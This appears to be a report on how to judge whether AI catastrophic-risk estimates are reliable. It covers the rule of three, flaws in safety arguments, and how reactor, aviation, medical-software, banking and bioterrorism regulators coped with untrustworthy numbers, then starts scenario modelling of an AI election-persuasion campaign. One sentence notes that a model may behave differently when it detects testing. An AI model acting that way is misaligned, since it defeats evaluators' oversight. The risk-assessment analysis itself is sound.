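Some estimates are lower than any available evidence could justify. Statisticians have a simple check for this, the rule of three. If something fails with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

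If $n$ trials produce no failures, they show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. If testers try 1,000 times to get instructions for a weapon out of an AI model and never succeed, they can claim a failure rate below 0.3% per attempt. If criminals then make a million attempts, as many as 3,000 successes would be consistent with the test. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 attempts without a success. A single success among them would raise the bound by more than half, to about $4.7/n$.

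The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers make 1,000 attempts using ten basic tricks, they have run closer to ten independent trials than to 1,000. Real attackers may also know tricks that the testers do not, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

For a yearly risk of catastrophe, each year is one trial, and there have been very few. Four years without a catastrophe show only that the probability was below about 53% a year. Showing from the record alone that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, during which AI would have to stay the same. If the disaster would kill everyone, even a long record is weak evidence, because nobody would be alive to observe a record that included the disaster. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point about particle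 colliders in 2005.

Nearly every low estimate of a catastrophic AI risk therefore depends on an argument, such as a model of the steps an attacker must complete. Relying on an argument is not a fault in itself, but the argument could be wrong.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to take this possibility into account. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really calculated the chance on the condition that its argument is sound. Let $q$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, $p_{\text{sound}}$ the report's own figure, and $p_{\text{flawed}}$ the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The overall chance is then

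$$p_{\text{overall}} = (1-q)\,p_{\text{sound}} + q\,p_{\text{flawed}}$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if so, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

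Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is an optimistic figure for the chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate, from a statistical model, that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Researchers who checked how hospital staff give drugs found that the dose was wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Most of those were rounding or copying mistakes, so 11% is probably higher than the rate of errors that matter. The retraction rate is lower than the rate of errors that matter, because journals retract only papers whose flaws somebody notices.

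An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. When the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. An argument with more steps also has more chances to go wrong. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, used about 30 steps to put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

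Arguments about AI are less reliable than arguments about colliders. In an invented case, an analyst puts the yearly chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe at one in a million. Suppose there is a 90% chance that test scores reflect what attackers can do, a 90% chance that the model of the attack is adequate if they do, and a 99% chance that the calculations are right. Together, these leave a 20% chance that the argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% when the argument is flawed, the overall probability is about 1 in 500. This is 20 times the regulator's threshold, although the analyst's estimate was 100 times below it.

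This method's weak point is that, as Ord and colleagues admit, hardly anybody knows what value to give $p_{\text{flawed}}$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. They use the formula mainly to work out what a safety claim requires. For the Large Hadron Collider, they supposed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance of the collider destroying the planet would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety report were only 1 in 10,000, $p_{\text{flawed}}$ would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no argument for a figure that low. In the AI example above, the analyst would have to show that the catastrophe has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance even if the analysis is wrong.

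One objection is that a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues agree in general but reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. The test therefore has little effect on high estimates. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave a 1.5% chance of a major human-caused epidemic if AI models acquire certain abilities. If there were a 20% chance that this figure is baseless, and a 1% chance of the epidemic in that case, the test would lower the estimate only to 1.4%.

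A second argument that does not depend on the first reduces the chance that both fail. This answers another objection, that no activity could ever pass because any argument might be flawed. CERN's physicists had three arguments about the danger from black holes in its collider. They expected any that formed to evaporate. If that was wrong, they expected stable black holes to keep their electric charge, in which case those made by natural cosmic rays would already have done any damage that the collider's could do. If that was also wrong, and black holes were stable and neutral, the long lives of dense stars ruled out any that could consume the Earth quickly. In the AI example, two independent arguments that each had a 20% chance of failing would have a 4% chance of both failing. Independent arguments are hard to find for AI, though, because most analysts use the same few benchmarks and consult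 experts who have read the same papers.

The legal paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) also uses this reasoning to criticize traditional risk assessment for leading-edge experiments. One of its examples is a talk at an Oxford conference in which Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of CERN's black-hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number.

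### Other assumptions, models and experts

An estimate can also be too uncertain to use if someone equally careful would have reached a different one. An earlier IPCC guidance note has a workable rule for this. Authors may give an order of magnitude if it stays the same under any reasonable set of assumptions, and should choose a less precise form if they cannot be confident in a range. SaferAI's ransomware model fails this test in places, where its human experts' estimates of the increase in damage were more than ten times those of its simulated experts.

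In *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, Flage and Aven, who work on offshore oil and gas risks, ask how much the inputs would have to change to reverse the conclusion. The estimate has significant sensitivity if a relatively small change is enough, and minor sensitivity if the change would have to be unrealistically large.

SaferAI's ransomware baseline, for example, assumes ten criminal groups and estimates losses of about $102 million a year. If a regulator had set a limit of $300 million, about 29 groups would be enough to reach it, with everything else unchanged. The simulated experts' 90% range for the number of groups using the best AI of October 2025 ran up to 58, which would mean losses of almost $600 million. A plausible value for this one input can therefore put the estimate over the limit, and better data on the other inputs would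 not prevent that.

The RHIC case shows how far competent analysts can differ. One group arrived at 2 in a billion a year, while a team including the physicist Wit Busza calculated a limit of 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the team described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After another scientist, Kent, pointed out problems, the team revised the limit to 1 in 50,000 and withdrew its opinion on what level of risk would be acceptable. Tegmark and Bostrom later put the limit for accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year. These figures do not contradict one another, because they are upper limits and some rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. But a regulator with a threshold of one in a million would have approved the collider based on some of them and rejected it based on others.

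Jackson and colleagues conclude from their workshop that the field will need several models for each risk. Confidence in the results should increase if models with different assumptions give similar results. If the results differ, researchers can see which assumptions matter. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well in the past. AI risk models have no such record, so any weights would be another guess. Agreement may also mean little if all the models take their inputs from the same benchmark.

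The workshop's participants also discussed ways to check a single risk model. One is to rank its inputs by their Shapley values, which divide responsibility for a result among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. If the ranking stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least consistent. Researchers could also test one part of the risk model separately. For example, they could run a trial to measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers with a particular task, and the modellers could compare the result with the value they had assumed.

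Jackson and colleagues borrow a set of validity tests for Bayesian networks from psychology and related fields. The tests check whether specialists think the network measures what it is meant to measure, whether it covers the whole risk, whether its structure matches how attacks are known to unfold, and whether its results agree with other signs of danger, such as simulated attacks. The hardest test is prediction. For example, in 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organizations in a month. A good network should have shown, using only the data available beforehand, that such a campaign was becoming likely.

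Only tests against real events or experiments can show that a model is accurate, because a model can be stable and seem sensible to specialists but still be wrong. Checks of stability and plausibility are more useful for rejecting estimates than for confirming them, since a result that changes with every new panel of experts cannot support a decision about a threshold.

### The strength of the knowledge behind a number

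Two estimates can have the same error bars but deserve very different amounts of trust. Flage and Aven explain this by treating every probability as a judgement about an event $A$ based on background knowledge $K$, written $P(A \mid K)$. On their view, the probability expresses the analyst's uncertainty and is not itself uncertain. But $K$ may contain false assumptions, which a reader can't detect from the number alone.

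Flage and Aven give the example of an explosion on an oil platform. An analyst has to give the probability that leaking gas will ignite, but has only a crude model of how the gas spreads. The analyst may report a definite probability, and should also state that it depends on a crude model. For each such weak point, they grade the uncertainty using four conditions.

| Subject of the condition | Minor uncertainty: all of these hold | Significant uncertainty: at least one of these holds |
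|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The phenomena are well understood and the models predict accurately enough | The phenomena are poorly understood, and models are missing or predict badly |
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable |
| Experts | Broad agreement | No agreement |

Anything in between counts as moderate. Analysts then combine this grade with the sensitivity test. A poorly understood factor needs more study if it could reverse the conclusion, but it can stay as it is if it hardly affects the result.

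By this standard, even the best-documented AI risk involves significant uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues list these limits of Bayesian networks for cyber risk: data is often unavailable, experts frequently disagree about the severity of theoretical threats, the phenomena are not fully understood, and the networks greatly simplify reality. Any one of these would be enough to class the uncertainty as significant. The scheme therefore flags weak estimates well but ranks them poorly, because it puts ransomware and loss of control in the same class. An assessor could get a finer result by reporting each condition separately.

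Two assessors could also disagree about the grades, for example about when a simplification becomes a "strong" one. Goerlandt and Reniers criticized the scheme as ambiguous in 2016, Flage and Aven answered, and *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses* (2017) continued the dispute. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) found hardly anything about the strength of knowledge in official standards, apart from a recommended practice for new technology by DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. In AI research, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reproduces Flage and Aven's conditions for people who test AI systems.

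The IPCC's guidance bases the form of an answer on how much is known. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe six levels, from A to F, and ask authors to use the most informative one their evidence allows.

| Level | What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, poorly understood or impossible to measure | A description of the evidence and of how far experts agree |
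| B | The direction of a change, but not its size | The direction, with a level of confidence if possible |
| C | An order of magnitude | The order of magnitude, with a level of confidence if possible |
| D | A range | The range, with a probability if possible |
| E | The probability of an event or outcome | The probability, if confidence is high or very high |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, if confidence is high or very high |

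Confidence here means a judgement about the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts, expressed in words from "very low" to "very high". It is separate from the probability, so an author can have high or very low confidence in the same estimate that an event has a 10% chance of happening. The requirement at levels E and F is the closest thing to a cut-off in the published guidance, since it allows authors to give a probability only when the knowledge behind it is good.

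SaferAI published its ransomware results as simulated distributions, the form for level F, but the evidence probably belongs at level B or C. Both panels expected AI to increase the damage to small firms but did not always agree on the order of magnitude. The severity of a loss of control belongs at level A for now. Evidence does not always fit one level. Hong and colleagues' trial with novices gave a proper statistical range for the effect of AI on laboratory tasks, as at level D, but did not establish the direction of the effect.

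### What the number is for

Whether an estimate is too uncertain to use depends on its purpose. Jackson and colleagues argue in their workshop report that a model used to set or enforce a threshold needs conservative assumptions and an upper bound on the risk. A lower bound or a rough direction may be enough for choosing which safeguards to work on first. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage, yet both predict that safeguard A prevents more of it than safeguard B.

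An uncertain estimate can still be used to rank safeguards if any error in it affects them all in the same proportion. Suppose a type of attack causes a yearly loss of somewhere between $10 million and $1 billion, and one safeguard would prevent half of the attacks and another a fifth. The first prevents more damage whatever the true loss is, so a risk manager can rank them without knowing it. But the manager can't tell whether the first is worth $20 million a year, because the damage it prevents could be anything from $5 million to $500 million. If the safeguards address different harms, such as ransomware and biological attacks, ranking them requires knowing roughly how large the two risks are relative to each other.

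In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, gave three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider any of them robust. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. The estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, so the highest is at least about 24 times the lowest.

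All three figures put the model past an eight-hour working day, but only some put it past a forty-hour week. If a developer had promised extra safeguards at forty hours, these figures could not show whether the promise applied. METR's doubts are a reason for caution even about the eight-hour conclusion, because the true value may not be close to any of the three.

A time horizon also measures capability, which is only a risk source. An estimate of harm based on METR's figures would include the spread in those figures plus the uncertainty of every step between capability and harm.

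### A decision procedure

A risk manager could apply these tests in the following order. The order is a suggestion, and no standards body has adopted it.

1. Write down the decision and, if there is one, the threshold as a number. Without a numerical threshold, the estimate can help to rank options but cannot clear a system for release.
2. Compare the estimate with the evidence. If it is lower than a clean record of tests or years could support, identify the argument it depends on and add the chance of harm if that argument is wrong.
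3. Grade the knowledge using Flage and Aven's four conditions, and choose the most precise form of answer on the IPCC's scale that the evidence allows.
4. Recalculate with a different curve for the tail, different assumptions and, if possible, a different model and different experts. Keep the widest range that results.
5. Compare that range with the threshold. If all of it is below, use the number. If all of it is above, reduce the risk or stop.
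6. If the range crosses the threshold, check whether affordable safeguards would bring the high end below it. If they would not, treat the number as too uncertain for this decision and assess the harm through scenarios or risk sources.
7. Keep the rejected number for comparing safeguards, provided that its errors affect all of them equally.

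## What have other industries done when they could not trust their numbers?

Regulators in older industries have also had to make decisions about risk when they did not trust the numbers. Some improved the numbers, while others chose rules that did not need them. Five cases, from nuclear power, aviation and medical software, banking and counter-terrorism, show the drawbacks of each choice and how much of each approach could apply to AI.

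### The Reactor Safety Study

American reactor regulation began without accident probabilities. In 1957 the government published an upper bound on the damage from a large reactor accident, but nobody then thought it possible to estimate how likely one was. According to EPRI, the electricity companies' research institute, regulators adopted deliberately pessimistic rules because they had little experience of nuclear power. For example, a designer had to show that a reactor would survive a "design basis accident", such as a burst cooling pipe, even if a safety system also failed.

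The Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, supplied the missing probabilities for two plants. His team traced the chains of failures that could melt a reactor core, estimated how often each component failed, and combined the results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced that someone living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of being killed in a reactor accident. The operating record alone could not support such a figure. Even by 1978, operators had run the largest commercial reactors for only about 300 reactor-years. With no meltdowns in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% per year on the chance of a meltdown at each reactor.

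After a congressman complained about the study, the NRC appointed seven specialists to review it, including some of its past critics and defenders. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that the error bars were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

Several of their reasons also apply to AI. There was little data on many failures, and Rasmussen's team had no good way to estimate common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several safety systems. The team defended its method with 50 cases in which predicted and observed failure rates agreed to within a factor of four. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that these cases were simple devices, such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depended on one well-known component.

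Lewis and colleagues also found mistakes in the statistics. The team's upper and lower bounds for the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail differed by a factor of a million. The team used the geometric mean of the two, which is a thousand times lower than the upper bound. Lewis and colleagues called this "most deplorable" because the lower bound had no relevance to whether a shutdown would fail.

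NRC staff corrected this estimate using defects found at real plants. At the Kahl reactor in Germany, all the new relays in the shutdown circuit were faulty because a plastic coating had not cured properly. Tests at the Monticello plant in the United States had revealed a similar problem. The new risk estimate was higher than the 1975 study's, and the staff recommended measures to limit the damage if a shutdown failed.

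Other errors made the plants look more dangerous than they were. For instance, the team gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the contractor Science Applications, Inc. concluded that the study's average was probably 12 times too high, but its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The contractor therefore agreed with Lewis and colleagues about the error bars, even though its assessment was favourable. Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, a television programme, that he thought Rasmussen agreed as well.

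The NRC accepted the review in January 1979. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing the Commission's support for the study's executive summary. The Commission also no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but they could not base a decision mainly on the study's probabilities. They could estimate the absolute probability that a system would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a pessimistic analysis.

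Lewis and colleagues had also advised that, when there is too little data, analysts should still map the possible accident sequences and state the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify" what cannot be quantified, except by giving bounds. Caputo and colleagues proposed something close to this for AI 47 years later.

About ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in an accident involving a series of equipment failures and human errors. The 1975 study had identified human error, small coolant leaks and disturbances in normal operation as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The study's ranking of dangers had therefore been useful even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable. Touzet and colleagues say that the accident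 showed the need to model how equipment failures and human errors interact, and that the use of probabilistic methods expanded significantly afterwards.

In April 1989, the NRC published a new draft assessment of five plants and had outside specialists review it. Today the NRC combines probabilities with engineering judgement.

Disagreement about the numbers has continued. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that plant risk assessments assume far fewer worker mistakes than experience shows. The NRC's advisory committee replied in 2000 that abandoning the method would be a disservice to the nation. The committee conceded that the critics had relied on summaries because they could not see the full assessments, and it asked the NRC to make access easier.

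Frank von Hippel, a member of the 1978 review, had a more basic doubt about whether the method could ever show, with high confidence, that a meltdown was much less likely than the limit set by experience. Better data on components does not fully resolve this doubt, because a calculation can still omit a way for the plant to fail.

### Attacks on nuclear power stations

Rasmussen's team chose not to calculate the risk of sabotage. Lewis and colleagues approved, because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence. The team did cite other analyses, which concluded that the worst sabotage should be no more harmful than the worst accident. This gave an estimated upper limit on the harm from an attack.

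In its security rules, the NRC also avoids estimating how often attackers will strike. It defines a "design basis threat", a set of attackers that every nuclear power station must be able to repel. The public version describes a well-trained, armed group that may have explosives, vehicles and help from an employee. The details are secret. Guards demonstrate their readiness in mock attacks.

A plant can pass or fail such a test without anyone knowing the probability of a real attack. But passing does not show how the plant would cope with a larger or better-equipped group, so the protection depends on who chooses the attackers to test against and how often they revise that choice. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the assumed threat in 1994, the year after terrorists bombed the World Trade Center and an intruder drove a car into the Three Mile Island site. It strengthened the assumed threat again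 after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both revisions came after an attack had shown what was possible. In 2007 the NRC decided not to require guards to defend against a hijacked airliner, which it considered a task for other parts of the government. That decision had little to do with how likely such an attack is.

### Software in aircraft and medical devices

Software fails when it meets circumstances that expose a mistake in its design, not because it wears out as a valve does, and every copy fails the same way in those circumstances. By the rule of three, engineers would have to run a program without failure for about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, to show from tests alone that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

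Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, a standard that sets the amount of checking according to the worst effect a software failure could have and does not require a failure rate. Its levels range from A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, to E, for software with no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers must produce more evidence that the code meets its requirements, and more of the checking must be independent. The level describes how carefully the developers worked, and engineers are not permitted to convert it into a probability of failure.

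This method depends on judging severity correctly. Software that automatically pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. Estimating how often the code contained errors would not have corrected that assumption.

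The 2006 edition of the medical-device standard IEC 62304 required manufacturers to treat the probability of a software failure as 100% if that failure could create a hazard. Manufacturers then classified the software by the injury that could result: class A for no injury, B for minor injury and C for death or serious injury.

The manufacturer of a pump that delivers a painkiller into a patient's vein must assume that the software will at some point command an overdose. The manufacturer can add a mechanical limit on the flow, which works whatever the software does, instead of arguing that the code is reliable.

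A 2015 amendment kept the assumption, used when choosing a class, that the software has a 100% chance of failing, but it gave manufacturers more credit for safeguards outside the software. If those safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, the software can go into class A. The standard removes the least reliable estimate, the probability of software failure, but leaves the others, so somebody still has to judge how likely a failure is to injure the patient.

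### Operational risk in banks

Operational risk is banks' term for losses from fraud, failed computer systems and other internal problems. Banks must hold capital to absorb these losses. Under the "advanced measurement approach", regulators allowed large banks to calculate how much capital to hold with their own models, which typically combined the expected number of losses with their expected sizes.

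The models had to estimate the loss that a bank would exceed in only one year in a thousand. Yet the standard minimum was five years of the bank's own loss records, and a bank new to the approach could start with three. Two reasonable curves can fit such a short record but give very different estimates of extreme losses, as with the AI estimates in the previous section. VoxEU's *When risk models hallucinate* describes this as a common problem in financial regulation, where models must forecast extreme events that do not appear in their data.

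The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed abolishing banks' own operational risk models in *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016). Its main objection was that banks' methods were complex and differed so much that their results could not be compared, which had reduced confidence in the capital banks reported. Regulators could not use the models to apply the same standard to every bank, so the Committee did not need to show which ones were wrong.

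The Committee's final version, part of *Basel III* (2017), uses a formula. Let $B$ be an amount based on the size of the bank's business, calculated from its accounts, and $L$ its average yearly operational loss over the past ten years. For all but smaller banks, the required capital is

$$K = B \times \ln\left[e - 1 + \left(\frac{15L}{B}\right)^{0.8}\right]$$

If $B$ is €270 million and the bank loses €18 million a year, the logarithm is 1 and the bank must hold €270 million. If its losses double, the requirement rises to about €335 million. If it has no losses, the requirement falls to about €146 million.

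Anyone with the accounts and loss records can check this calculation. But losses from a risky new business may take years to show up in the formula, and the formula still counts old failures after a bank has repaired its controls. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, tested the first proposed version and found that it did not respond properly to changes in a bank's risk and could not distinguish between banks with different risks.

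The final rules let national regulators ignore past losses, and the European Union chose to do so. Capital then depends only on the size of the business, so two banks of the same size hold the same amount even if one loses twice as much. *U-turn on SMA comparability sparks anger*, a trade press article, reported complaints that the Committee had abandoned its aims of simplicity, comparability and sensitivity to risk.

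According to *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, banks still planned to use the models for Pillar 2, a separate part of the rules that deals with the risks of the individual bank. The Committee had therefore removed the models from the standard minimum requirement but left them a role in examining particular banks.

### The bioterrorism risk assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by the risk of a terrorist attack. Its analysts divided an attack into steps, such as choosing an agent, obtaining it and releasing it. They gave each step a probability and combined these probabilities with an estimate of the casualties.

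The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed this work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It recommended that nobody use the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected its faults. One fault was that the model treated terrorists' choices as random, like equipment failures, although terrorists can observe a country's defences and change their plans.

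Suppose that terrorists are equally likely to use agent A or agent B, and that an attack with either would kill 1,000 people. A new vaccine reduces the deaths from an attack with A to 100. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll of an attack falls to 550. But if the terrorists hear about the vaccine and all switch to B, the toll remains 1,000. A model with fixed probabilities would therefore overstate the vaccine's benefit by 450 lives per attack, since the vaccine would have saved none.

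The committee still wanted numerical models, but simpler ones that treated terrorists as intelligent opponents pursuing their own aims, with clearer mathematics that outsiders could check. The department continued to produce revised assessments. Unlike the errors in the reactor shutdown estimate, this fault could not be fixed with more data on past events, because the next attackers may respond to new defences.

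### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Where regulators or reviewers chose it | Number it avoids | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed scenario | Nuclear security | How often attackers will strike | Real attackers may be stronger than the defined ones |
| Checking in proportion to severity | Aviation software | How often the software fails | Someone may underestimate the severity |
| A worst-case assumption | Medical software | Whether the software fails | The chance of injury after a failure still needs a judgement |
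| A simple formula | Banking | The size of very rare losses | It reacts slowly, or not at all, to changes in risk |
| Better quantification | Reactor accidents and bioterrorism | None | The estimate may remain unreliable for years |

Where these industries did without a number, they still set a definite requirement, such as a mock attack to defeat, a software class whose requirements must be met or an amount of capital to hold, rather than just describing the risk. They also left out only the number that nobody could estimate well. Nuclear regulators, for example, do not rely on an estimate of how often attacks happen, but they know in detail what a damaged reactor can release.

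Industries can also combine numerical risk estimates with fixed requirements. Touzet and colleagues found both in all five industries they examined: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. An airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Banks calculate the probability of losses, but must also show that they would survive a simulated severe recession. The fixed tests set a minimum standard, and analysts use probabilistic models to look for dangers that the tests have missed.

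The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the strictest of these examples. It certifies that a submarine's hull will keep out water and that the submarine can recover from flooding. Inspectors accept only verifiable evidence, such as measurements of the hull or records of where its steel came from. Nobody can verify a probabilistic risk assessment this way, so the Navy does not use one for certification. For new technology with no track record, engineers do estimate probabilities, such as the risk of a lithium-ion battery fire, to help improve the design.

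SUBSAFE thus uses estimates where knowledge is weakest, which is where Caputo and colleagues would stop relying on them. The two positions are compatible, because a rough probability can help an engineer choose between two battery designs without proving that either is safe enough.

### Which remedies fit AI

AI shares several of the problems that led to these remedies. As with aircraft software, every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, so one way around its safeguards can work on every copy at once. This is the kind of common-cause failure that Rasmussen's team could not quantify. The bioterrorism reviewers' warning that attackers adapt also applies to criminals and terrorists who use AI. If one developer blocks dangerous requests, attackers can switch to another developer's model, so a risk model that treats their choices as fixed would overstate the benefit of the safeguard. And if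 each developer calculated its own risk with its own method, regulators would face the same problem that the Basel Committee had with banks.

The remedies are harder to transfer to AI. Rasmussen's team could focus on one event, a melted core, and discard every sequence that did not lead to it. Even then, Lewis and colleagues thought that no list of sequences could be complete. A general-purpose AI model has no single equivalent event, since people could use it for fraud, sabotage or weapons research. Reactor sabotage was also manageable without a probability because its severity was limited, but the harm from a general-purpose model has no such limit. Losses from a cyber attack on one company's network may have a plausible maximum, but loss of control has no agreed maximum short of human extinction.

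The rules for software would also be hard to apply to general-purpose AI models. A flight-control program has a defined job, so engineers can determine the worst effect of its failure and check its code against its requirements. A general-purpose model might always belong in the highest class, level A, because somebody could use it for something catastrophic. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers train such a model on data instead of designing its parts, so they have no complete plan of how it works. The developers could not supply the evidence that level A requires, or that SUBSAFE inspectors would accept for a submarine hull. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proven safe.

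The assumption in IEC 62304 is easier to apply to AI. A developer could assume that the model *will* help an attacker who asks, and then examine what else could stop the attack, such as checks on who can buy dangerous materials. But no single safeguard outside an AI model works against every misuse in the way that an infusion pump's flow limiter works against every software error that leads to an overdose. Attackers will also look for ways around the safeguards that exist.

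A formula like the banks' would need a measure of size and a record of losses. The computing power used to train a model could serve as the measure of size, although it is only loosely related to harm. A regulator might obtain a usable loss record for ransomware. But $L$ would be zero for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the developer would benefit from having no recorded losses even though that is weak evidence of safety.

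Better quantification worked for reactors partly because the technology changed slowly. The two plants in the 1975 study, Surry and Peach Bottom, were still running when the NRC assessed them again in its 1989 draft, so fourteen years of operating experience, research and criticism could improve estimates for the same reactors. AI developers often replace their leading models within a year, before much evidence about them has accumulated. Some parts of a risk model could be reused when the AI model changes, such as the steps of a ransomware attack or the cost of restoring a company's files. But estimates of how much the AI adds to each step would need new tests for almost every release.

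## How does scenario-based modelling work?

In scenario-based modelling, an assessor works out how a harm could happen and how far an AI system could help to bring it about, without needing a probability for each step. Caputo and colleagues call for systematic ways of developing scenarios but do not describe one. Engineers and AI risk modellers have published most of the parts, and an assessor can combine them into six steps:

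1. Define the harm.
2. Choose a representative set of scenarios.
3. Write each scenario as a causal chain.
4. Find the steps that most of the scenarios share.
5. Grade the evidence for each step.
6. Record the assumptions and omissions.

An AI-run persuasion campaign before a national election is a suitable example because it damages the information environment, a harm that Caputo and colleagues consider inherently qualitative.

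### Defining the harm

One risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, is the use of AI for large-scale disinformation, surveillance, censorship or propaganda that aims to manipulate politics, public opinion and behaviour. This definition covers an activity and its purpose but does not require damage, so a campaign that nobody believed would still fit it.

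A scenario has to end in an outcome, which the assessor might define as "a covert AI-run campaign changes who wins a national election". This harm is definite but hard to observe, because nobody can rerun the election without the campaign. The assessor therefore also has to state what would count as evidence, such as surveys suggesting that the campaign changed enough votes to account for the winner's lead.

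The definition also excludes campaigns that may do lasting damage without changing the winner, such as one that convinces the losing side that officials rigged the count. The assessor can widen the definition or treat this damage as a separate harm.

### Choosing the scenarios

Caputo and colleagues recommend a core set of representative scenarios because they think mapping every way a general-purpose AI system could cause harm would be difficult or impossible. One way to choose the scenarios is to prefer, as SaferAI does, common attacks in which AI would make a difference. Murray and colleagues also look for attacks that were impossible before language models, which is necessary because a set chosen only from past cases would leave out new kinds of attack.

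The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, built its AI scenarios with the help of morphological analysis and groups of experts. In morphological analysis, the analyst lists the main features of a situation and the possible values of each, and then examines the combinations. For the election, the features could be the attacker (a foreign government, a criminal group or a company), the method (private conversations, a fake recording or false voting instructions) and the target (undecided voters, the rival's supporters or first-time voters). These give 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, combinations. After discarding those that make little sense or nearly repeat another, the assessor might keep three:

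- **Private persuasion:** a foreign government uses AI-run accounts to befriend undecided voters and gradually win them over to one candidate.
- **Fake recording:** a criminal group releases an AI-generated recording of a candidate two days before the vote.
- **False instructions:** a company working for one candidate sends the rival's supporters personal messages with the wrong polling date.

All three involve deliberate misuse. Caputo and colleagues want scenarios to also cover failed safeguards, effects on society as a whole and interactions between systems. Touzet and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others that distinguishes harms caused by an AI system's competence from those caused by its incompetence. An example of incompetence would be a popular chatbot giving thousands of people the wrong polling date. This could change the winner without any campaign, so the assessor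 would have to widen the definition of the harm to include it.

The Centre for Future Generations does not claim that others could replicate its method everywhere. A different team might choose other features for the election and produce different scenarios.

### Writing the chain

According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario includes the first event, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where safeguards could succeed or fail, and the final harm. The private persuasion scenario could look like this.

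| Part | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| First event | Ten weeks before the vote, a foreign government pays a contractor to help one candidate | Intelligence agencies discover the plan |
| Conditions | The race is close, and the contractor has a capable AI model and knows which voters are undecided | Data protection limits what the contractor can find out about voters |
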